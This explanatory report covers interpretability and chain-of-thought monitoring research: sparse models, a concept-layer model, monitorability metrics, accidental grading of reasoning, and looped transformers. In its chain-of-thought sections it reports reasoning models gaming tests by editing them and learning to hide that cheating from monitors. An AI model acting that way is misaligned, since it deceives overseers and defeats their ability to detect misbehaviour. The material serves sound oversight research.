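Predicting something new is a more demanding test of understanding. Researchers examined how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. Certain channels detect opening brackets. An attention head then averages their output over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. If the average is high enough, a second head causes the model to produce two closing brackets.

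Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, then after ten tokens a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list reaches twenty tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

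The team tested the complete model on long nested lists, and it did fail to close them properly. They also used the circuit to devise the opposite test, putting stray opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list. This raised the average and caused the model to close the list twice.

Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may well use a similar average, though a different mechanism could produce the same mistake. Either way, the researchers found a fault in dense models by studying a more readable one, and they knew which inputs to try before they had seen the fault. Auditors would like to find more serious faults this way.

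Tracing a circuit is much harder without knowing the task in advance. The components in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other components with another 1,217 connections. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. Even the circuits the team did explain, which it chose because they looked simple, each took a researcher about a day.

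Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how much of a sparse model people can understand without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least three quarters of the weight's effect on fresh text, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than a quarter.

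| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15% |
| Second sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the second model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture. Individual weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as those in the dense one. But in OpenAI's model, 85% of the surviving weights had none. Some of those have too little effect to need explaining, yet even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter had a reliable rule.

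### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, this sets a developer back 3.3 to 5 years. Even with fiftyfold annual growth, the delay is 14 to 21 months.

Sparse models take this much compute to train because their nonzero weights are scattered across the matrices, and AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. A model with one nonzero weight in a thousand should need very little arithmetic if the zeros are skipped, but the team's training software wasn't suited to skipping them. A very wide sparse model therefore took about as much compute as a very wide dense one, while a dense model of the same capability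 can be far smaller.

Some of this is wasted effort that engineers could remove. For example, many neurons stop working during training, and the team expects that better methods will revive them. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* rules out parity with dense models even on purpose-built chips, because the chips would need extra space for wiring to carry each weight separately to where it is used.

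Larger models offer a better tradeoff between capability and readability. If the team makes a model larger but keeps the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss falls and its circuits get simpler. The larger model has more places for the same number of connections, so training can produce a better arrangement. However, current software also uses compute on the additional zeros.

Nobody has shown that the improvement continues very far. The team found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the leading language models have many billions. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, listed both this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems. The range of 100 to 1,000 comes from small models, so we can't infer from it whether the multiple grows, shrinks or stays constant with scale.

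Leo Gao, the lead researcher on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, doesn't expect to train frontier models with sparse weights. In his summary of the paper, he describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Such a model couldn't compete with current products, but researchers could study it to learn what to look for in those products.

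### Bridges to dense models

A developer could avoid most of the running cost by deploying a dense model and using a sparse one to explain it. The team tried this by training a sparse model alongside a small, already trained dense model. It connected corresponding layers with bridges, which are small networks that translate the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back.

Training rewards the bridges for accurately translating activations between the sparse and dense models. It also runs the first few layers of one model, translates the activations, finishes the computation in the other model, and rewards the pair when the output matches what the dense model would have produced alone. If the output matches no matter which layer the switch comes after, the sparse model's steps probably correspond to the dense model's.

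The team then tested whether a change to the sparse model had the expected effect on the dense one. It gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, found the sparse channel that recorded the quote type, and set that channel to its value for a single quote. After the bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked but had a weaker effect.

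The two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random weights, which is some further evidence that they work alike. But two small edits fall far short of explaining a whole model. A bridged sparse model of a frontier system would also be very expensive, so the team suggests training one only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI sees two ways around the inefficiency, which are extraction from dense models and finding cheaper ways to train readable ones.

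### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, used a much cheaper method. It released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. The model has 32 ordinary transformer layers, then a layer that expresses the model's activations in terms of concepts, and then the step that produces probabilities.

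Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from documents, merged them into 33,732 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. Most concepts are topics, such as investing or risk, but some describe style or tone. In a small study run by the company, people saw the words most strongly associated with a concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. Some concepts were unclear from the start, since 17% of responses in an earlier round judged the words incoherent.

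Let h be the list of numbers that comes out of the last ordinary layer. The concept layer estimates how strongly each known concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each estimate by that concept's own list of numbers and adds up the results to get k. It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels, to get u. The residual r is whatever remains:

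r = h − k − u

The final step gives every possible token y a score, which software then converts into a probability. It calculates the score by multiplying h by a list of weights for that token, W(y), and adding up the products. Because h = k + u + r, the score splits into three parts:

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y)

If a token's score is 10, for instance, the known concepts might contribute 4, the unknown ones 5 and the residual 1. The first two parts can be split further by individual concept. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one prediction, so the list is short enough to read.

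The three parts always add up exactly, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. This would be true even if the concepts were useless, so training has to make them useful. It rewards the model for detecting the known, labelled concepts, for using the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones leave out, and for not duplicating information between the two. It also drops the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

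Steerling is a diffusion model, so it learns by filling in masked tokens and can generate several at once. This training makes it easier to find out which words in a prompt mattered, because the model is already used to input with words masked out. The model can also retrieve training documents that resemble its output, although Guide Labs doesn't claim that those documents caused the output.

### How much of a prediction passes through concepts

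To measure the concepts' share, Guide Labs ignores signs and divides the contributions of known and unknown concepts by the total of all three parts. The average for the finished model is 87.6%. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave the figure as over 84%.

These figures combine the known and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts that people have named. In the example above, the combined share is 90%, but the known concepts account for 40%. An auditor can see that an unknown concept contributed but must still work out what it stands for, and the unknown concepts outnumber the known ones three to one.

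Ignoring signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts contribute 6, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1. With signs ignored, the concepts' share is 11/12, or 92%, even though the residual provides half of the final score of 2. Removing the residual is a better test, and Guide Labs reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

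Users can also try to control the model by adding a concept's list of numbers to its activations. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts and had another language model score the results from 0 to 2. After some training on such edits, Steerling scored higher for expressing the concept than an earlier version that was given the concept in its prompt (1.25 versus 0.91), but lower for the quality of its text (1.06 versus 1.59).

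### What the scaling runs measured

To measure how much the concept layer reduces capability, Guide Labs trained diffusion and autoregressive models of many sizes with and without it. Autoregressive models are the usual kind, which predict one token after another. Each pair used the same data and underlying design, so comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of transparency on capability than comparing finished products.

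The company summarises the result as a small, fixed offset, which sounds like a constant compute multiple. But the offset is a change in the scaling exponents, and with a constant multiple the exponents would be equal. Here the loss falls faster with the concept layer:

| Type of model | Loss exponent, plain | Loss exponent, with concepts | Implied change in the compute multiple for each tenfold increase in compute |
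|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | Falls by 28% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | Falls by 46% |

The last column is calculated with the method in the previous section. If the plain model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.060) and the concept-layer model's to C^(−0.070), the compute multiple is proportional to C^(0.060/0.070 − 1), or about C^(−0.14). Taken literally, these exponents imply that models with the concept layer would eventually become better than plain ones as compute grows.

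Guide Labs suspects that the smallest models exaggerate how quickly loss falls as models with a concept layer grow. The list of concepts has the same length for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million weights in its ordinary layers, but only 4% of Steerling. The layer therefore hurts small models much more than large ones, which makes the loss appear to fall unusually fast. The estimates of irreducible loss also look wrong. For autoregressive models, the estimate drops from 1.86 to 1.19 when the concept layer is added, but a layer that only splits up the activations can't make text more predictable.

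A second exponent describes how the best model size grows with compute. It is higher with the concept layer in autoregressive models and lower in diffusion models, so it isn't evidence of a general disadvantage either.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of compute. The budgets Guide Labs lists for these comparisons run from 6×10^18 to about 3×10^20 operations, a factor of roughly 50, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Budgets for models with and without the layer overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20. Steerling itself used 7.6×10^22 operations and had a loss of 2.72, higher than both the 2.25 predicted by the simple trend and the 2.61 predicted by a formula that included irreducible loss. The unusually fast improvement therefore didn't last, at least in this run, which also used a different mixture of data.

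The runs show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. The concept layer also holds a smaller share of the weights in larger models, which is a good reason to expect that its size won't cause such a penalty. But the runs don't establish that the penalty is a constant multiple, or how large the multiple would be for a frontier model. To measure the multiple at Steerling's scale, Guide Labs would need to train a plain model of the same size on the same data.

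The concept layer seems to work better in larger runs. Models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and route more of each prediction through concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separated the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and unknown ones apart, while more data brought each concept's meaning closer to its label. These measures all describe the concept layer, so they don't show that the layers below it become easier to understand.

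### Steerling against other models

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used between two and sixteen times as much compute, average 57.8%. Steerling is about 11% behind in relative terms, close to the 10% that Guide Labs gives. It beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but is far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on a single benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Steerling scores 44.4% on it, up from 14.0% before a final stage of training that included a lot of mathematics. Without GSM8K, Steerling averages 52.9%, slightly below LLaMA2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%.

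This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of Steerling's problems had nothing to do with transparency. During its main training run, for example, the software masked too many tokens, and the model's scores on knowledge questions fell. The comparison does show that a company can build a working language model of this size with a concept layer, but not whether the layer takes 1% of the compute budget or half of it.

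### Why the two costs differ

OpenAI's rule applies to every weight matrix, so it constrains each step between the input and the output. Steerling's 32 ordinary layers have no such rule, so they can use superposition as freely as the layers of any other model. The concept layer only has to describe their output. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

When the sparse model closes a quotation, a researcher can follow how it finds the opening quote mark, identifies its type and copies that type to the end. In Steerling, a concept related to programming might raise the score of a double quote mark. The researcher would learn that the concept contributed, but not how the layers below found the opening mark or why they activated that concept. Those layers could also have relied on something the concept's label doesn't mention, which is a problem for auditors in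 particular.

Hardware accounts for part of the difference in computing time. If chips handled scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks, sparse models would need much less computing time, but no more of their computation would be readable. Steerling's concept layer, by contrast, uses the same block arithmetic as the rest of the model.

But Steerling loses little capability partly because its residual lets information bypass the known and unknown concepts. Guide Labs also trained a model of about 1.5 billion weights without the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through those concepts. Its loss was clearly worse from the start and stayed worse. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage and chance is 25%, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. The company kept the residual, partly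 because it didn't know how the penalty would change in a larger model.

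## Written reasoning and the cost of keeping it readable

OpenAI and Guide Labs had to constrain their models to make them readable, but reasoning models became readable without such constraints. Developers trained them to write out a chain of thought before answering because this made them better at mathematics and programming. The text turned out to be mostly in ordinary language, so for a time the models became more transparent as they became more capable.

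### Why hard problems produce text

A language model with 32 layers does at most 32 rounds of computation in a row for each token. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that researchers call this limit the model's depth, and that even the best models can't solve a complex problem within it. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but in an ordinary transformer information only moves up through the layers, so the model has to write a token and read it back in to get a result from the top layer to the bottom.

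Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes two layers. The model can do 16 steps per token, so it needs at least seven rounds and has to write something down after each of the first six. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

Depth explains why the model writes out its reasoning, but not why people can read it. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely in future and so favours whatever text leads to right answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggest that this text is likely to be in human language because the models first learned from human writing.

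Experiments with hints support the argument from depth. A researcher adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's text mentions it. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports the same pattern in eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using the hint required real computation, it appeared in the text. Overseers can therefore expect to see misbehaviour that requires extensive reasoning. To catch simpler misbehaviour, they depend on the model's tendency to write down reasoning it could have left out.

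### What a monitor gains from the text

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues measured how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI trained its then most advanced model on programming tasks, a second model, GPT-4o, checked its work for cheating. The model in training discovered two ways to get credit without solving the task, and both spread to nearly all the tasks. Each left a recognisable trace in the code, so the team could count how many cases there were and how many the monitor had caught.

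| What the monitor saw | First shortcut caught | Second shortcut caught | Both together | Alarms that matched a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor missed 5% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 40% when it couldn't. The last column understates both monitors' precision because some alarms counted as false were for other kinds of real misbehaviour. GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it was checking, which is encouraging for efforts to oversee systems more capable than the overseer.

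These two shortcuts were simple and very common, though, and the researchers noticed one of them at about the same time as the monitor flagged it. The figures can't include cheating that both the monitor and the researchers missed.

The text can be this useful without being a complete record of the model's computation. Baker and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful with respect to some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. It must also be legible to the monitor. If the chain of thought is in French and the monitor can only read English, the monitor fails even though the information is there.

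*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A clear explanation that skips the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage. A developer can easily estimate both by giving any capable language model a standard prompt for scoring the reasoning, so it is practical to track them across models. Neither measure directly tests whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

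### What could end the opportunity

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025 with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another. Its argument is that models which reason in human language give overseers a chance to see an intention to misbehave, and that developers could lose this chance without meaning to. It therefore asks them to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Between them, the position paper, Baker and colleagues, and *Monitoring Monitorability* describe these dangers:

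- Developers may reward or penalise the text itself, for instance to make it fit to show to customers.
- They may penalise length to save money, which pushes reasoning out of the text and into the activations.
- Long reinforcement learning may move the text away from ordinary language, since it rewards right answers whether or not anyone can read the working.
- Larger models do more computation per token, so they may need to write less.
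- New architectures may reason without text.

Each of these offers the developer a model that is cheaper, more capable or easier to sell. Developers got readable reasoning from the first reasoning models without giving anything up, but keeping it may mean turning down improvements. Researchers call what a developer gives up a "monitorability tax", and they have used the term for two rather different kinds of loss.

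### The cost of leaving the text alone

Since a monitor can detect cheating in the chain of thought, a developer might use it to train the model not to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced reasoning model. They gave it programming tasks in which it was able to edit the tests its code had to pass, but told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once the researchers undid the edits.

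Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more, and its chain of thought openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all of it.

The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model discussed some sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, then altered a test instead.

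An example with invented numbers shows why this is a bad trade-off. Suppose the ordinary model cheats in 60 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 58, while the model trained against the monitor cheats in 30 and the monitor catches one. The second model cheats half as often, but 29 of its cheating attempts go undetected, compared with 2 for the first. A developer relying only on the monitor would see cheating fall from 58 cases to one and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

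For this reason Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept the loss of performance. The loss is real, because early in the experiment, training against the monitor produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the ordinary one. A developer who could measure cheating independently could stop training at that point and keep the gain. But the researchers could see when the text stopped being informative only because they had built tasks in which cheating was easy to detect.

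They also tried using the monitor after training. They discarded any attempt it flagged and let the model try again, up to 32 times. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it takes more compute to run and fails if acceptable attempts are too rare. The chance that all 32 attempts are rejected is 19% if 5% of a model's attempts are acceptable, and 72% if only 1% are. Midway through training, the ordinary model often ran out of attempts.

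The experiment is a warning about combining strong pressure with a weak monitor. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues accept that it would have caught such simple cheating if it could. More complicated cheating may also be hard to carry out without written reasoning about it, but the researchers expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

Developers sometimes put pressure on the text for reasons they could easily satisfy another way. A company that wants to show customers its model's reasoning can have another model write a summary and leave the original unedited. Baker and colleagues see no easy substitute when the aim is a more capable or cheaper model. They measured the performance at stake in solved programming tasks, so it doesn't translate into a compute multiple like those for sparse models.

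### How to score a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing a developer uses to make a model easier to monitor. To find out how much this computing could improve monitorability, the researchers first needed a general way to measure it, so they developed three kinds of evaluation.

An intervention evaluation changes part of a model's input and tests whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. For example, researchers might add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model picks the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, the hint probably accounts for about two-thirds of the hinted answers given when it is present. A good monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the written reasoning behind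 those answers.

A process evaluation uses problems with few possible solutions. If every correct proof must use one of two theorems and the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of those theorems in the text.

An outcome-property evaluation uses tasks whose results show what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated. The monitor then has to find evidence that the model decided to cheat.

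The score in each case combines two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. Unlike common measures such as accuracy, this score stays the same when misbehaviour becomes rarer, as long as the monitor is just as good at recognising it, so it allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates.

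The same feature makes a high score less reassuring in deployment. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. But if one task in a thousand involves misbehaviour, about 91% of its alarms will be false, and somebody will have to deal with them.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models of the time fairly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and short ones were hard to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies also helped.

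### The cost of a smaller model that writes more

Because longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a developer can make a model more transparent by using more computing power. Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they write, so a developer can make the swap mentioned earlier, replacing a large model at a low setting with a smaller one at a higher setting. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports a large gain in monitorability and a small loss of capability from this swap.

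The extra computing the swap takes depends on the two models. The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. If the smaller model has a fifth of the weights and writes eight times as much, it needs 1.6 times the computing. If it writes twenty times as much, it needs four times the computing. Customers also wait longer for an answer, since the model produces tokens one after another.

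Even a multiple of 1.6 adds 60%, which is far more than the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that OpenAI's sparse models need. The developer also doesn't have to invent a new architecture, and could reserve the more readable arrangement for risky tasks.

The swap works when the larger model is running at a low setting, because a smaller one can then match it by writing more. If the most capable model is already writing as much as is useful, smaller models may be unable to match it at any setting. Developers could then use the swap to make monitoring easier for ordinary work but not for the hardest tasks, where misbehaviour might do the most damage. However, a model working on the hardest tasks is already writing a lot, which makes it easier to monitor.

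### When training harms readability

Some rewards that affect the chain of thought do not make it less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes examining what a model must do to earn both the reward for its chain of thought and the reward for its output. If writing out the correct steps also leads to the correct answer, the two rewards support each other. If the output reward favours cheating and the chain-of-thought reward penalises any mention of it, the model can earn both by cheating without mentioning it. The framework predicted how training would affect the ability to monitor the chain of thought in two test environments, one involving hidden flaws in code and the other a running record of coin flips.

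Google has seen the harmful combination in one of its small training runs. The safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which the reward could depend on the chain of thought. During the run, the share of cheating attempts with no mention of cheating in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of cheating attempts rose by as much, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the text, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text likely caused the drop in mentions.

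Reinforcement learning that rewards only results seems less harmful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale of frontier models in late 2025. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that this training can even improve monitorability, though the gains depend on the training data.

Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the text C reduces uncertainty H about the output Y:

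I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given C)

If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the uncertainty is one bit. If a reader of the text can predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53 bits. The calculation doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. Bakker and Anwar applied this training to three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. But a text can make an answer predictable without giving the real reason for it, so the method is more promising for detecting harmful outputs than for explaining them.

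### Grading by accident

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the risk of putting training pressure on the chain of thought, and both discovered that they had done so by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each attempt. If the grader's input includes the chain of thought, an attempt may get a lower score because that text looks bad. Training then makes such text rarer, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

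*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed it in less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. An earlier model, Opus 4, had the same problem, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training against the chain of thought.

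A little work would have prevented most of this. Redwood estimates that a few hours would have uncovered the larger error, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check. A random sample of 100 episodes has about a one in 4,000 chance of missing an error that affects 8% of episodes, but it would almost certainly miss one that affects 0.01%. These mistakes didn't give Anthropic a more capable model, so they are poor evidence that transparency and capability conflict. They may be better evidence that developers work too fast to protect something they say they value, although Redwood notes that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not rely much on the chain of thought.

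Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also seen chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial, because seeing the chains of thought had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected.

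Redwood staff examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, the model might have mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received a lower score only in those. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), but the training run was so large that even this might have taught the model to leave such goals out of its written reasoning. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at around 3%.

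A model trained this way would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so a monitor could still stop it. But investigators looking for hidden objectives would lose evidence that the model might have revealed unprompted. Monitorability scores can stay the same despite this loss. The review also depends on trust in OpenAI, because outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the company used, and some of its reassurances rest on evidence it hasn't published.

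Banning graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidental grading isn't the main reason. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between their private reasoning and their answers, so training that makes the answers look good also changes the reasoning. A new model can also pick up uninformative habits if its developer trains it on text from an older one. Greenblatt thinks this kind of pressure affects what a model tends to write down more than what it needs to write down.

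### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines initial training on text, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. For each, it looks at two indirect signs of how monitorable a model will be. One is how well the model can reason without writing a chain of thought. The other is controllability, or how well the model can shape its chain of thought when asked to.

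The ability to reason without writing improves as a base model's perplexity falls. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training.) Perplexity is another way of stating prediction loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The basic aim of this stage of training is to lower perplexity. A developer who never puts pressure on the chain of thought can therefore still end up with a model that needs it less. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) presents further evidence for the connection.

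This changes the first premise of the dilemma. With the sparse models, a developer gives up capability to gain transparency, but here improving capability reduces transparency as a side effect, even if the developer leaves the reasoning text alone. One remedy is to use a weaker base model and have it write out more of its reasoning, which takes the extra computation described above. The amount of extra computation would probably grow over time, as the gap widens between the best base model and one that still has to reason in writing.

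The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase models' control over their chains of thought. This seems to conflict with results that OpenAI published in March 2026, which showed that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and got worse with more training after the base-model stage. Both can be true if some kinds of reinforcement learning increase control and others reduce it. But the earlier results no longer support a general expectation that further training will keep the text honest.

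Neither sign directly measures monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can disguise its text may not do so. OpenAI acknowledges that both signs are imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Outsiders can follow this only if developers publish the relevant measurements. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers create and publish monitorability evaluations. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's suite, along with code for computing the score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the text helps monitors detect it. Its audit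 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. Publishing these figures takes little computing power, though they may make a developer look worse by comparison.

Changes in architecture can reduce a model's need for written reasoning more abruptly than gradual improvements in prediction do. The November study found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model is harder to monitor than earlier models.

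## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that leaves no text

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In the company's own tests, it was more capable and better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chain of thought gave monitors less information. According to press reports, OpenAI had also changed the architecture so that the model could compute for longer before writing a token. Some safety researchers suspect that this change made the model harder to monitor, while OpenAI attributes the difficulty to rising capability in general. If the researchers are right, OpenAI gave up some transparency for performance and could have avoided this, whereas a loss caused by rising capability would have been much harder to avoid.

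### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. In a design that researchers call recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, some of the layers run several times before the model writes anything. Geiping and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights and produces a token in five steps:

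1. Two opening layers turn the input into a list of numbers, e.
2. The software fills a second list, the state s, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers takes in e and s and computes a new state.
4. The same block runs again on e and the new state, and repeats this for a chosen number of passes.
5. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The repeated step is

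sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R is the four-layer block, with the same weights on every pass. The block receives e afresh each time, so the input doesn't fade as the passes go on. During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32. The model therefore learned to produce a usable state after few passes or many, and whoever runs it can choose the number.

To see what the loop contributed, Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without it on the same data. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored about five times as high on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The two versions were much closer on a test that mostly requires recalling scientific facts. This is expected because extra passes give the model more steps for a calculation but no more weights to store facts in. The looped model also does far more computation with the same number of weights,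 so the comparison doesn't establish that looping is the best use of that computation.

Huginn kept improving on some reasoning tests until it used about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights. It runs about 1.5 billion of its weights in a loop, and 32 passes through the loop account for nearly all of that computation.

Fortune (2026) reports that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. The saving probably comes from holding fewer weights in memory and writing fewer tokens before the answer. The passes themselves don't save computation, since each takes about as much arithmetic as four new layers would. A developer who saves money by having the model write fewer tokens also leaves less for a monitor to read.

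### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without writing anything a person could read. Counted in layers, Huginn's depth after r passes is

2 + 4r + 2

The previous section used the example of a calculation with 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes two layers. Here is how often Huginn would have to write something down to get through it:

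| Passes | Layers in sequence | Steps per token | Times the model must write before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 32 | 132 | 66 | 1 |
| 64 | 260 | 130 | 0 |

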